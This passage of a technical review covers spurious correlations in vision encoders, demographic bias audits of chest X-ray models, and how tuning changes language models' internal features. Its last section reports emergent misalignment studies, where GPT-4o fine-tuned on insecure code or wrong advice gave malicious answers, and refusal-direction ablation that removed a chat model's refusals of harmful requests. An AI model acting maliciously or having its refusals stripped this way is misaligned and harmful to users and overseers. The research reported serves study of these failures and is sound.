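
These networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so their knowledge of birds might have come from there. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch on pictures with an easy feature on top, a handwritten 0 or 1, and a harder one below. The harder feature was another pair of digits, a coat versus a dress, or a car versus a truck. When the top and bottom always agreed in training, the networks used only the top digit, and their worst-group accuracy was zero. A new readout could still recover the harder feature for the digits and the clothes, but not reliably for the vehicles. When 1% of the training pictures were counterexamples, it could recover all three. So supervised training can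 suppress a hard feature too, but in these tests a few counterexamples were enough to preserve it.

Retraining only the last layer has a limited effect when the encoder represents one feature much more strongly than another. On pictures with conflicting shape and texture, such as a cat with elephant skin, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on ImageNet pictures with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, whereas training the whole network on such pictures gave 81.4%. The last layer therefore accounts for some of the texture bias, but apparently not most of it.

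Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used the same procedure to compare encoders. Group DRO, an alternative to ordinary training, minimises the loss of the worst-performing group, so it needs a group label for every training picture. Before the last layer was retrained, worst-group accuracy was 68.9% for ordinary training and 90.7% for group DRO. Afterwards, it was 91.1% and 89.9%. Group DRO had therefore mainly improved the weights of the last layer, and the encoder from ordinary training was just as good as the one from group DRO.

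Small differences between papers' results mean little, because the score for the ordinary ResNet-50 also varies between papers. It is 74.9% in one study, 68.9% in another, and 64.9% in *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025).

Izmailov and colleagues also compared starting weights for a ResNet-50: random weights, weights from supervised training on ImageNet, and weights from three self-supervised methods (DINO, SimCLR and Barlow Twins). They trained each network with labels on the new dataset, then retrained its last layer. Supervised pretraining gave the best results, the self-supervised methods were close behind, and random weights did poorly on Waterbirds. Because every network was trained with labels, the experiment doesn't show how well the self-supervised encoders would do if left frozen.

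Training an encoder on Waterbirds adds little if the encoder has already learned features of birds. A ResNet-50 whose encoder was not trained on Waterbirds reached 88.2% with a new last layer. A larger network, trained on a bigger version of ImageNet whose classes include many of the same birds, reached 94.0% before its encoder was trained on Waterbirds and 94.3% after. Izmailov and colleagues therefore advise against using Waterbirds as the main measure of how well a method learns features.

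The same caution applies to current self-supervised encoders. *A²* reports worst-group accuracies of 90.4% and 94.0% for two small versions of DINOv2 with last-layer retraining. The 1.1-billion-parameter version reached 94.9% without group labels, but it used centre crops, which remove much of the background. These good results don't show that DINOv2 would ignore the background in pictures of objects it represents less well.

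The scale of a frozen encoder's features also affects how much a readout relies on the background. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) removes correlations between features and rescales them to equal variance before fitting the readout. This improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with DINO and other encoders. A readout can fit the data well with small weights if it uses a large background feature, and equalising the variance reduces that advantage.

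### Why a new last layer helps

Retraining the last layer had seemed to help even when the new data were as unbalanced as the old, and it was hard to explain why. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) first suspected that neural collapse was the reason. The representations of each class's training pictures might have collapsed to one point, determined mostly by the common groups. Fresh pictures whose representations had not collapsed might then let gradient descent find a readout with a wider and fairer margin.

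Their measurements did not support this. The classes had not collapsed even after more than three times the usual amount of training. The new readout was still far from the maximum-margin solution after ten times the usual number of steps, and a group's margin was a poor predictor of its test accuracy.

They next varied the share of counterexamples in each of the two stages, from one for every 20 matching pictures to equal numbers, while keeping the total amount of data fixed. Retraining clearly helped only when the second stage was better balanced than the first, and it hurt when the second stage was less balanced. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy after retraining correlated above 0.9 with the worst-group accuracy of a whole network trained at the same balance. Part of the apparent free gain on Waterbirds in earlier work came from using the validation set, which has far more counterexamples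 than the training set.

So the last layer is a cheap place to use counterexamples, but someone still has to find them.

In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied the method to a harder test, photographs of skin lesions. Almost half of the benign cases had a coloured patch on the skin, and none of the malignant ones did. To create the missing group, Le and colleagues pasted patches onto some of the malignant cases in the validation and test sets.

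| Group | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

The worst group improved by 21 points, but the false alarm rate on benign cases without a patch rose from 6% to 22%. Le and colleagues take these results, and maps of what individual units respond to, as evidence that retraining doesn't remove all reliance on patches. Some units that kept large weights responded to the patch when there was one and to the lesion otherwise.

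The accuracies suggest that much of the change has a simpler explanation, the balance of classes in the retraining data. Before retraining, the classifier was equally inaccurate on malignant cases with and without a patch, so the pasted patches hardly affected those predictions. Malignant cases were rare in training (1,914 against 14,445), which by itself makes a classifier less likely to predict them. Retraining on the balanced validation set removed that bias, so accuracy rose on malignant cases and fell on benign ones without a patch.

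After retraining, accuracy on malignant cases was higher with a pasted patch (98.6%) than without one (85.8%). The new readout may have learned to treat the pasting itself as a sign of malignancy, since every malignant validation case with a patch had a pasted one. Units that respond to both lesion and patch are not conclusive either, because a readout can use another unit to subtract the patch. Le and colleagues caution that their maps may be inaccurate and that the findings may not apply to other datasets.

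### Penalising reliance without counterexamples

Fel and colleagues studied a case where the training labels give a model no reason to rely on the bird rather than the background. In their training set of 2,066 birds, the background always matches the bird. They trained all the layers of a small DINOv2 with a three-layer readout, and its worst-group accuracy was 51.6%.

Their remedy uses the difference of means as the background direction v. They estimate it from 128 extra images, which show each of 64 birds once on land and once on water. They average the 64 differences between the paired representations and scale the result to length one. Each pair shows the same bird, so the bird's contribution largely cancels. The calculation doesn't require knowing which birds are waterbirds.

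Training then minimises

task loss + λ · average of (∇s · v)²

where s is the classifier's score, ∇s is its gradient with respect to the representation, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For a linear readout, ∇s · v is just the w·v of the first section. In the earlier two-number example, the readouts (1, 2) and (3, 0) both give a score of 3 to every waterbird on water and −3 to every landbird on land, so their task loss is identical. The penalty is 4λ for the first and zero for the second. With the penalty, training therefore prefers the readout that uses only the bird, which gives a waterbird on land a score of 3 instead of −1.

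Fel and colleagues tried seven versions of the penalty. One multiplies the gradient along v by the image's own position along v. Another replaces that position with a different image's and penalises the change in score. Because the encoder changes during training, they recomputed v from the same 128 images every 100 steps. With the penalty on the final representation, worst-group accuracy ranged from 93% to 97.7% across versions. Each test group has only 128 images, so the best and worst versions differ by about six images. Accuracy was lower with the penalty at an intermediate layer, ranging from 85.9% to 93.8%.

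When the encoder was frozen, every version exceeded 95% with a linear readout and 94% with a three-layer readout. The penalty could then change only the readout, so a probe could still detect the background equally well. When the encoder is also being trained, optimising against a probe can make that probe less reliable.

The choice of direction mattered more than the version of the penalty. In another test on the frozen encoder, using the average difference as the direction gave a worst-group accuracy of about 90%, while using the weights of a logistic probe for the background gave about 80%. The least-squares direction for predicting the background gave 61% to 63%.

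The training set contains no counterexamples, but the 64 pairs include some, which aren't marked. Someone who knew the type of each bird could retrain the last layer on those pictures instead of using the penalty. The penalty is therefore most useful when people can vary a feature but can't easily label the examples for the task.

Readouts on the same frozen encoder can also learn to rely on different parts of an image. Fel and colleagues trained readouts on DINOv3 with photographs of chainsaws, penalising reliance on either the saw or the wood. Masking the wood lowered the score of the readout meant to use wood by about 75%, while masking the saw barely changed it. For the readout meant to use the saw, masking the saw lowered the score by about 63%. They also trained a readout for golf balls that relied mainly on the tee when the picture contained one and on the ball otherwise.

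Fel and colleagues' last vision experiment concerns collapsed lungs. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest drain, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the disease. They trained a linear readout on RAD-DINO, a self-supervised encoder for chest X-rays, using 576 patients with both the condition and a drain and 576 with neither. Its worst-group accuracy was 33.3%, compared with 56.0% for the same readout trained on balanced data. Penalizing a drain direction closed most of the gap.

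They also tried to find the shortcut automatically. They took 120 units related to the diagnosis from a sparse autoencoder and had a language model look at example images to judge which units marked something other than the disease. With one version of the instructions, which didn't mention drains, the language model still picked out units for drains, electrode leads, printed text and image borders. Penalising several directions built from the chosen units worked as well as or better than training on balanced data in several cases.

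This is promising, but the test set has just 25 patients per group, so the gap between 33.3% and 56.0% is about six patients. Even the balanced readout was barely better than guessing in its worst group. The team also computed the automatic method's directions from 600 X-rays that they had balanced using drain labels, so the experiment doesn't show that the method would work where nobody has labelled the shortcut.

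## Patient characteristics in chest X-ray encoders

Chest X-ray encoders contain information about a patient's age, sex and race. These are harder to deal with than a chest drain, which is an object in the picture that people can agree should not affect a diagnosis of collapsed lung. Nobody can edit age, sex or race out of an X-ray, and some of them are related to disease for medical reasons. A classifier built on one of these encoders might base its diagnosis partly on these characteristics, and then make more mistakes for some groups than for others. Showing that this happens requires evidence that the classifier uses the characteristics, and separate evidence that this use causes unequal errors.

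### What encoders reveal about patients

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) gave an early warning in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*. They ran X-rays from CheXpert, a Stanford dataset, through an encoder that another team had released the year before. They then compared the sexes and three racial groups along the three directions in which the representations varied most, which also separated ill from healthy patients. Ten of the 12 comparisons showed a significant difference, against four of 12 for a DenseNet-121 trained on CheXpert's disease labels.

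Classifiers built on the frozen encoder were also less accurate for some groups. Glocker and colleagues scored the classifiers by the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. Compared with the average over all groups, this score was about 7% lower for women on the label "no finding" and about 11% lower for Black patients on pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs).

This encoder was trained with labels, although people often associate the term "foundation model" with training without them. It was pretrained on ordinary photographs, then given supervised contrastive training on more than 800,000 X-rays, which software had labeled normal or abnormal based on the radiologists' reports. In the small linear model, such training removed any property unrelated to the label. Here sex remained among the strongest directions, either because it was related to abnormality in these data or because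 the classes were far from collapsed. The comparison with the DenseNet doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because all the DenseNet's layers were fine-tuned on the hospital's own images, while this encoder stayed frozen. Glocker and colleagues expected to find similar biases after fully self-supervised training, but no chest X-ray encoder trained that way was publicly available at the time.

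Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined CheXzero, a version of CLIP trained further on X-rays and their reports, in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*. They fitted linear probes to the frozen encoder and compared them with three radiologists on 480 X-rays. The probes reached an AUC of 0.92 for recognising women, 0.94 for patients aged 18 to 40, and 0.78 for Black patients. The radiologists did fairly well on sex, much worse on age, and hardly better than guessing on race. The result shows that X-rays contain this information. Radiologists might also learn to see it, since the probes were trained on labelled examples and the radiologists had no practice at the task.

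Encoders trained on images alone may carry even more. Reports don't routinely mention a patient's age or weight, so an encoder trained to match reports has less reason to represent them. *Exploring scalable medical image encoders beyond text supervision* (2024), which introduced the self-supervised RAD-DINO, proposed this explanation. Its linear probe identified the patient's sex 99.6% of the time and chose the right one of five age ranges 72.3% of the time. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, compared three encoders on CheXpert:

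| Encoder | Trained on | Age (AUC) | Race (AUC) | Sex (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | Biomedical images with text | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| DINOv2 | General images alone | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| RAD-DINO | Chest X-rays alone | 0.90 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

The order fits the explanation, but other differences between the models could also produce it. BiomedCLIP's representation has a third fewer dimensions than the other two, and RAD-DINO's training images included CheXpert. A linear probe can predict a patient's sex almost perfectly even from DINOv2's representation, so a model doesn't need specialised training on X-rays to encode sex.

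### Removing a characteristic and retraining

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, tested the step from encoding to use on 230,697 X-rays of 60,518 patients. The images come from MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital that links them to medical records. The team studied 24 attributes (age, sex, race, body mass index and 20 other diagnoses) and ten findings, such as an enlarged heart. Two of the six encoders in the main analysis had learned from labels, two from images alone and two from images with text. None had seen the Boston X-rays during training. For every combination of attribute, finding and encoder, the audit had four steps:

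1. Fit a linear probe to measure how well the attribute can be read from the frozen representation.
2. Use linear regression to predict each number in the representation from the attribute, and subtract the prediction.
3. Train a new linear classifier for the finding on what remains.
4. Subtract its AUROC from that of a classifier trained on the original representation.

AUROC is another name for the AUC. A drop of 0.018 means that, out of every 1,000 pairs of one X-ray with the finding and one without, the classifier puts about 18 more in the wrong order. For an attribute with two values, the second step is equivalent to subtracting each group's average from its members' values. If one number in the representation averages 0.6 for men and −0.2 for women, the program subtracts 0.6 from every man's value and adds 0.2 to every woman's, so both groups average zero.

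| Attribute | How well a probe reads it | Link to the findings (mean size of log odds ratio) | Drop in AUROC after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.383 | 0.018 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 0.775 | 0.347 | 0.015 |
| Age | R² = 0.555 | 0.226 | 0.012 |
| Acute kidney injury | 0.708 | 0.354 | 0.011 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.830 | 0.237 | 0.0015 |
| Sex | 0.942 | 0.091 | below 0.001 |

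The second column gives AUROCs, except for age, where it gives R², the share of the variance that the probe explains. The probes predicted sex better than any other attribute, but removing it made almost no difference. Heart failure was harder to predict, and removing it caused the largest drop. An auditor who ranked attributes by probe accuracy would therefore check the wrong ones first.

The odds ratio between attribute and finding was a much better guide. Suppose a finding appears in 240 of 400 X-rays from patients with heart failure and in 300 of 600 X-rays from other patients. The odds are 240/160 = 1.5 with heart failure and 300/300 = 1 without it, so the odds ratio is 1.5. (Kim and colleagues add 0.5 to each of the four counts to avoid division by zero, which here changes the ratio only to 1.498.) Its natural logarithm is about 0.40, close to the average for heart failure in the table.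 Kim and colleagues ignore the logarithm's sign, so an attribute that makes a finding rarer counts as much as one that makes it more common. In their regression, each additional unit went with an extra drop of 0.029, so we would expect a drop about 0.012 larger at an odds ratio of 1.5 than at 1.

Odds ratios explained 50.6% of the variation in the drops. They don't explain why the drop for race is only an eighth as large as the drop for age, since both have about equally strong average links to the findings. Kim and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to race being linked to only a few findings, and largely through other diagnoses.

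The attribute rankings differed very little between the six encoders. The rank correlation between any two was at least 0.969, and all six had the same top five attributes. Once the regression included the odds ratio and the finding, adding the encoder's identity did not detectably improve it. In this experiment, whether an encoder was trained with labels, images alone or text made no visible difference to which attributes the classifiers used.

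### Why the accuracy drops

Six encoders, two per kind of training, are few for such a general conclusion, and the two of each kind also differ in other ways. Kim and colleagues estimate that they could have missed an encoder effect of up to about 2% of the variance. Every readout was also a linear classifier trained on the same findings in the same patients, which would tend to make the results similar.

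The drop has more than one possible cause. A hypothetical encoder outputs a single number, +1 for fluid in the lungs and −1 for no fluid, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Half the patients have heart failure, and fluid is present in 70% of them and 30% of the others. The encoder carries no information about heart failure beyond the fluid itself, but its number averages 0.4 for patients with heart failure and −0.4 for the rest. Subtracting each group's average from its patients' numbers lowers the AUROC for detecting fluid from 0.92 to 0.87. A stronger association between fluid and heart failure moves the averages further apart, so the subtraction removes more of the fluid signal. Part of the relationship between odds ratios and drops therefore comes from the procedure. Similarly, Kim and colleagues describe their measure as associational because it doesn't distinguish reliance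 on heart failure from reliance on features that accompany it.

*Shortcut or Overlap?* (Sharma, 2026) tries to separate two reasons a classifier may use age. Older people in the data may be ill more often, which Sharma calls a shortcut, or the disease may change the image in the same way as ageing does, which he calls an overlap. Sharma erased the average difference between the sexes, and between patients over and under 60, from the representations of RAD-DINO and two versions of DINOv2. This lowered the AUC for enlarged hearts and pleural effusion by 0.013 to 0.026. He then paired each ill patient with a healthy one of the same sex and nearly the same age, and repeated the erasure within these pairs. Because removing any two directions can lower the AUC, he also subtracted the drop caused by erasing randomly reassigned ages and sexes. The remaining drop was within 0.001 of zero, and he concludes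 that the original drops reflected shortcuts.

That conclusion is plausible but uncertain. The ill patients were on average five years older, so in the unmatched data the difference between old and young patients also contained some signs of disease. Erasing that difference could lower accuracy even for a classifier that did not use age, and this effect would also disappear after matching. The test can also miss a real overlap. When Sharma planted a large overlap in representations of retinal photographs, erasure lowered accuracy by 0.125 on all patients, but on matched patients it lowered accuracy by only 0.007 more than random erasures did, because the classifier recovered most of the lost signal from other features.

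As with the background in DINOv2, linear removal leaves some information behind. Kim and colleagues' nonlinear probes could still predict sex with an AUROC of 0.97 and race with 0.91. For example, suppose a number in the representation is +2 or −2 for men and +1 or −1 for women, with both signs equally common. Both groups average zero, so subtracting the averages changes nothing, and a linear probe on this number can't tell the groups apart. A nonlinear probe that uses the number's absolute value can identify sex every time. When Kim and colleagues removed five attributes with a nonlinear method, the effects for sex and race were still the smallest, though not zero, at about a fifth of the effect for heart failure.

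All the main results come from one hospital, with many emergency and intensive-care patients. The diagnoses came from discharge codes, which doctors may have assigned partly because of what the X-ray showed. Leaving out the five conditions most likely to be affected barely changed the slope, from 0.029 to 0.027. A regression fitted to nine findings predicted the drops for the tenth better than a constant did in only six of ten cases, so a hospital can't reuse the regression from the Boston data. No public collection outside Boston links chest X-rays to diagnoses in the way needed to repeat the whole study.

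### Unequal errors between groups

Kim and colleagues measured unequal accuracy separately, as the difference in AUROC between the best-served and worst-served groups. Across nine encoders, including three whose training data overlapped with the Boston X-rays, the gap among four racial groups averaged 0.069. Removing race lowered AUROC by an average of 0.0015. Removing heart failure, atrial fibrillation and age together lowered overall AUROC by 0.026 but did not change the average gap between sexes or between age groups. Removing race reduced the racial gap only from 0.071 to 0.070.

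The last result is mostly a consequence of arithmetic. Subtracting group averages shifts the score of everyone in a group by the same amount, so a linear classifier with fixed weights would rank the patients within each group exactly as before. Removing race this way can change a group's AUROC only if retraining changes the classifier's weights. The experiment is therefore a weak test of whether removing race makes a classifier fairer.

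The racial gap is also partly noise. It is the best group's score minus the worst group's, which can't be negative, so sampling error makes it average more than zero even when the groups' true scores are equal. With four equal groups and a standard error of 0.03 in each, the gap would average about 0.06. Averaged over findings and encoders, the groups' AUROCs lay between 0.752 and 0.767, which suggests that no group's AUROC was consistently much lower than the others'.

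Differences between groups are larger once a threshold turns the classifier's scores into yes-or-no answers. Suppose healthy patients' scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and average 0 in one group and 0.3 in another. If every score above 1 counts as ill, the false-positive rates are 16% and 24%. If ill patients' scores are also shifted by 0.3 between the groups, both groups have the same AUROC.

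In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray classifiers, built on nine public encoders, on data from two hospitals, in Boston and Stanford. Within each hospital, no classifier showed a significant racial difference in AUROC, but many had significantly different false positive rates across racial groups. In one hospital, 107 did, with a median difference of 12 false positives per 100 X-rays without the finding. In the other, 54 did, with a median difference of 6. Yang and colleagues' results for CheXzero look similar. CheXzero more often wrongly declared some groups healthy, including women, younger adults and Black patients, and it less often raised false alarms for those groups.

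Lotfinia and colleagues also made the most direct comparison of training methods. They trained encoders on the same Boston X-rays with a contrastive loss, labels, or reports, and the pattern held for all three. These encoders all started from DINOv3, so all had some self-supervised training, but the pattern also held for an encoder with random weights. Unequal false positives therefore don't require a pretrained encoder, and changing the training method is unlikely to remove them. They may come from differences in how common the findings are, which were as large as 20 percentage points between racial groups in Kim and colleagues' data.

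This helps to reconcile Kim and colleagues' results with those of Askari and Golnari, who found that removal did reduce some gaps. They erased age, sex and race from BiomedCLIP with LEACE and measured how often a classifier labelled X-rays with disease as "no finding". This rate was 16.7 percentage points higher for patients under 40 than for the largest age group before erasure, and 5.4 points higher after it. With RAD-DINO, the gap fell only from 13.6 to 10.1. Shifting a group's scores can change such error rates without changing its AUROC. But with BiomedCLIP, erasure also moved patients over 80 from 2.7 points below the largest group to 3.5 above it, and overall AUROC fell by about 0.02. Each figure averages only three training runs. As an alternative to linear erasure, *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2026) separates disease features from demographic ones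 during training, and reports fairer results on four CheXpert tasks for groups defined by several characteristics at once.

An encoder can have a larger gap between groups and still give better results for every group. In *Advancing human-centric AI for robust X-ray analysis through holistic self-supervised learning*, Moutakanni, Bojanowski and colleagues (2026) trained the encoder RayDINO on 840,000 X-rays without labels or text. They then trained classifiers on one sex and tested them on the other. RayDINO classifiers did significantly worse than those trained and tested on the same sex in all four comparisons. The same was true in three of four comparisons for ARK6 and two of four for UniChest, two encoders trained with human annotations. They take this as a sign that self-supervised encoders may be more sensitive to differences between the sexes. But RayDINO classifiers trained only on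 women had an average AUROC of 0.801 on men, while the better of the other two encoders reached 0.793 after training on men. When tested on women, RayDINO classifiers trained only on men averaged 0.781, compared with 0.772 for the better of the other two after training on women.

RayDINO also matched or beat ARK6 in all nine combinations of training and test age groups. After training on the Boston data, it reached 0.789 on X-rays from Brazil, compared with 0.767 for the best rival. RayDINO has more than three times as many parameters as any of its rivals, so training without labels may not be the reason for its lead. Moutakanni and colleagues argue, perhaps correctly, that an encoder trained without annotations has learned none of the bias in them, but the images still reflect whom the hospitals treated and how they took the X-rays. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, CheXzero had smaller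 gaps than a DenseNet trained on labels in tests on the Boston collection, but generally larger ones on four other collections.

### False alarms from automated detectors

Software can run many such checks at once, but the results need calibration. In *ShortKit-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) present a toolkit that counts how many detectors flag a characteristic in a representation. Of the 13 detectors they evaluated, three raised a false alarm every time on artificial data with no group difference.

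Without those three detectors, agreement on race in RAD-DINO's representation of the Boston X-rays falls from 5 of 13 detectors to 2 of 10. One of the remaining two also always raised a false alarm when the artificial representations had 512 numbers, and RAD-DINO's have 768. That leaves one detector, which looks for clusters. The toolkit's stricter rule produced no false alarms on the artificial data, where it required agreement from at least seven of the 12 detectors that could run.

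The toolkit's linear probe flagged sex in most encoders but never race. Cajas and colleagues suggest that race is encoded in a weaker or nonlinear form. A simpler explanation is that they had only about 1,270 Boston X-rays with race recorded and combined all non-White patients into one group. Kim and colleagues used 182,084 X-rays, and their linear probes distinguished Black from White patients with AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.90. Most of these detectors test whether a characteristic is encoded, not whether the model relies on it.

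### Repeating the audit at a hospital

A hospital can probably assume that its encoder reveals age and sex, but it can't learn from published studies how these characteristics are related to disease among its own patients. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend calculating local odds ratios between each finding and common diagnoses, and examining the strongest links first. The auditor should then repeat the removal and retraining on local X-rays, using the same kind of readout as the product. If that readout is nonlinear, a linear probe can't confirm that the removal worked. Repeating the test with shuffled attributes shows how far accuracy would fall after any removal. The auditor can also repeat it on matched patients to see whether the drop depends on the local link between the attribute and the disease.

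The auditor should count missed findings and false alarms for each patient group at the threshold the hospital will use, and shouldn't choose the groups by odds ratio. Sex and race would rank low by that measure, yet false-positive rates can differ widely between racial groups. The margins of error should allow for several X-rays coming from one patient. If the groups differ in error rates but not in AUROC, Lotfinia and colleagues suggest looking at the threshold for each group before retraining the model. Using separate thresholds would require the hospital to know each patient's group when it reads the X-ray.

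The audit also has to cover the final version of the product, because fine-tuning can make a model's score more strongly correlated with age. Sharma fine-tuned RETFound, a self-supervised encoder for retinal photographs, on 420 eyes in which the patients with glaucoma were older than the healthy ones. The AUC for glaucoma hardly changed, from 0.826 before fine-tuning to between 0.827 and 0.837 in three runs. But among healthy eyes, the correlation between the glaucoma score and the patient's age rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50. On a larger set of 6,713 eyes, where age was less strongly related to the diagnosis, it rose only from 0.11 to about 0.15.

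## Language models before and after training on labels

Vision encoders usually have one main kind of training, so the earlier comparisons needed two networks. Chatbots learn first from raw text and then from labels, so researchers can compare a network with its own earlier version. This rules out differences in architecture and starting weights, but it doesn't separate the effect of the labels from that of the new text that comes with them.

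### Three losses in sequence

A language model is pre-trained on ordinary text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the cross-entropy for the token that actually follows, as in a classifier with tens of thousands of classes. This training is self-supervised because the labels come from the text itself. The resulting model is called a base model.

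Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, keeps the next-token prediction loss but changes the training text. The model learns to predict answers to requests, and each answer serves as a long label that people wrote or chose, often from another model's output.

Preference training uses pairs of answers to one request, with a label from a person or a model for the better one. A common method is direct preference optimization (DPO). Its loss is

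loss = −log σ( β·(Δ₊ − Δ₋) ), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Δ₊ is the change in the log-probability of the preferred answer since the start of this stage, Δ₋ is the same for the rejected answer, and β is a constant. At the start, both changes are zero and the loss is 0.69. With β = 0.1, the loss is 0.47 both when Δ₊ = 2 and Δ₋ = −3 and when Δ₊ = 6 and Δ₋ = 1, because it depends only on Δ₊ − Δ₋. DPO therefore rewards whatever distinguishes the preferred answers from the rejected ones, whether or not the labellers had it in mind.

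Some developers add a final stage of reinforcement learning, in which a program checks the answers, for example in mathematics.

### A persona feature in GPT-4o

For DINOv2, we wrote a readout's score as a sum of terms z·(d·w), where z is how active a feature is, d is its direction, and d·w is its effect on the output. Tuning can add a new direction, make an old feature more active, or change its effect. Suppose a feature has an effect of 2 before and after tuning, but its activation on ordinary requests rises from 0.1 to 1.5. Its contribution grows from 0.2 to 3, even though the model already encoded the feature and the later layers respond to it as before.

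Something like this seems to happen in emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on insecure code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, extended this to bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, such as health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning on wrong answers in any one field made the model broadly misaligned, but fine-tuning on correct answers did not. When somebody needed money quickly, one model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

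The OpenAI team trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million units on the model's middle layer to find out what had changed, using text from GPT-4o's pre-training data. They applied it to the finished chat model before and after the narrow fine-tuning and ranked the units by how much their average activation rose on 44 test questions. They then steered the model with the top 1,000 units, adding a multiple of each unit's direction to the middle layer at every token.

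The unit with the strongest influence on misalignment had the tenth-largest rise. It responds mostly to quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training text, so Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" unit. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. Several other influential units responded to sarcasm, including one that responded to long passages of satirical bad advice.

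The first of these steering results matters most here because the original chat model had not been fine-tuned on bad answers, and its later layers already turned this direction into malicious text. Fine-tuning made the feature more active. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also caused broad misalignment, even though a reward is a single number, which carries far less information than a written answer. This too suggests the labels selected something the model already had.

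A small amount of further training largely reversed the effect. Wang and colleagues took the model they had fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it on secure code. After 35 training steps, using fewer than 150 examples, misalignment on the test questions had fallen to 0.1%, a single ambiguous answer. Training on correct health advice instead reduced it to 0.5% in the same number of steps. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour had not quite returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code, so the advice mainly stopped the bad behaviour from spreading to other topics.

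Two features of the design limit what it says about labels. The "before" model was the finished chat model, which had already been through instruction and preference training, so the study does not compare a base model with its tuned version. And an autoencoder fitted to pre-training text can hardly have a unit for something that only fine-tuning creates. The method was bound to describe the change in terms of old features. (The autoencoder's other limits are the same as for vision models.)

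*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) repeated the comparison on several models. Most of the 200 features with the largest changes had no obvious connection to alignment. Among the rest, features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay rose in every model, while features for refusal, empathy and the model's identity as an assistant fell.

### Features that are there before the labels

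*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that such features come from pre-training. The researchers used 17 checkpoints saved while the open model OLMo 3 7B was learning from raw text. At each checkpoint, they had the model write as two contrasting characters, such as an evil one and a harmless one, and took the difference between its average representations for the two as the direction for that trait. After only 0.22% of pre-training, they could extract a direction that steered the model. The directions for some traits formed later, and the one for humour was barely effective even at the end.

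Directions from early checkpoints also steered the finished chat model, despite all its later training on labels. This is surprising because the earliest directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the direction at the end of pre-training. Steering with the evil and sycophancy directions had less effect after preference training than after instruction tuning, so preference training seems to have weakened the model's response to these directions without removing it.

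*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a similar result for emergent misalignment itself. The relevant directions were extracted before any misaligned model existed and then tested by intervention, with random directions as controls.

The model's internal representation of truth also survives tuning. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, fitted probes for true and false statements to the base model Llama 3.1 8B and applied them to Meta's chat version. On six sets of statements, these probes scored between 2.3 points lower and 3.8 points higher in accuracy than probes fitted to the chat model itself. Steering with the base model's truth direction flipped the chat model's answers about as well as steering with the chat model's own direction.

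*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) describes probes trained to detect harmful requests in four base models. The training prompts came in contrasting groups that shared the same alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program) and how to kill a person. Tsatsos applied each probe unchanged to two models derived from its base model, a chat version and a reasoning model fine-tuned on another model's written reasoning. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUC changed by at most 0.027 on similar contrasting prompts and by between −0.015 and +0.053 on a separate set of prompts.

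Geometry explains part of this. If the direction between two groups turns by 30° and nothing else changes, a probe along the old direction still measures cos 30°, or 87%, of the distance between them. The reasoning models kept more, 88% to 98%. On the separate collection, the probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of the prompts that only sounded harmful.

### Features that tuning may add

Refusal is the clearest example of a behaviour that changes. Tsatsos's probes could tell harmful requests from harmless ones in base models including Llama 3.1 8B, but Du and colleagues found that this model refused only 21% of harmful requests, while Meta's chat version refused 98%. A base model can evidently represent a request as harmful and still continue the text instead of refusing.

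Du and colleagues computed a refusal direction for each model as the difference of means between harmful and harmless requests. They then used directions from three models to change the behaviour of Meta's chat model, with 100 requests of each kind:

| Direction taken from | Harmful requests refused after removing it | Harmless requests refused after adding it |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 98% | 0% |
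| Base model | 95% | 8% |
| Tülu 3, after instruction tuning | 36% | 98% |
| The chat model itself | 1% | 100% |

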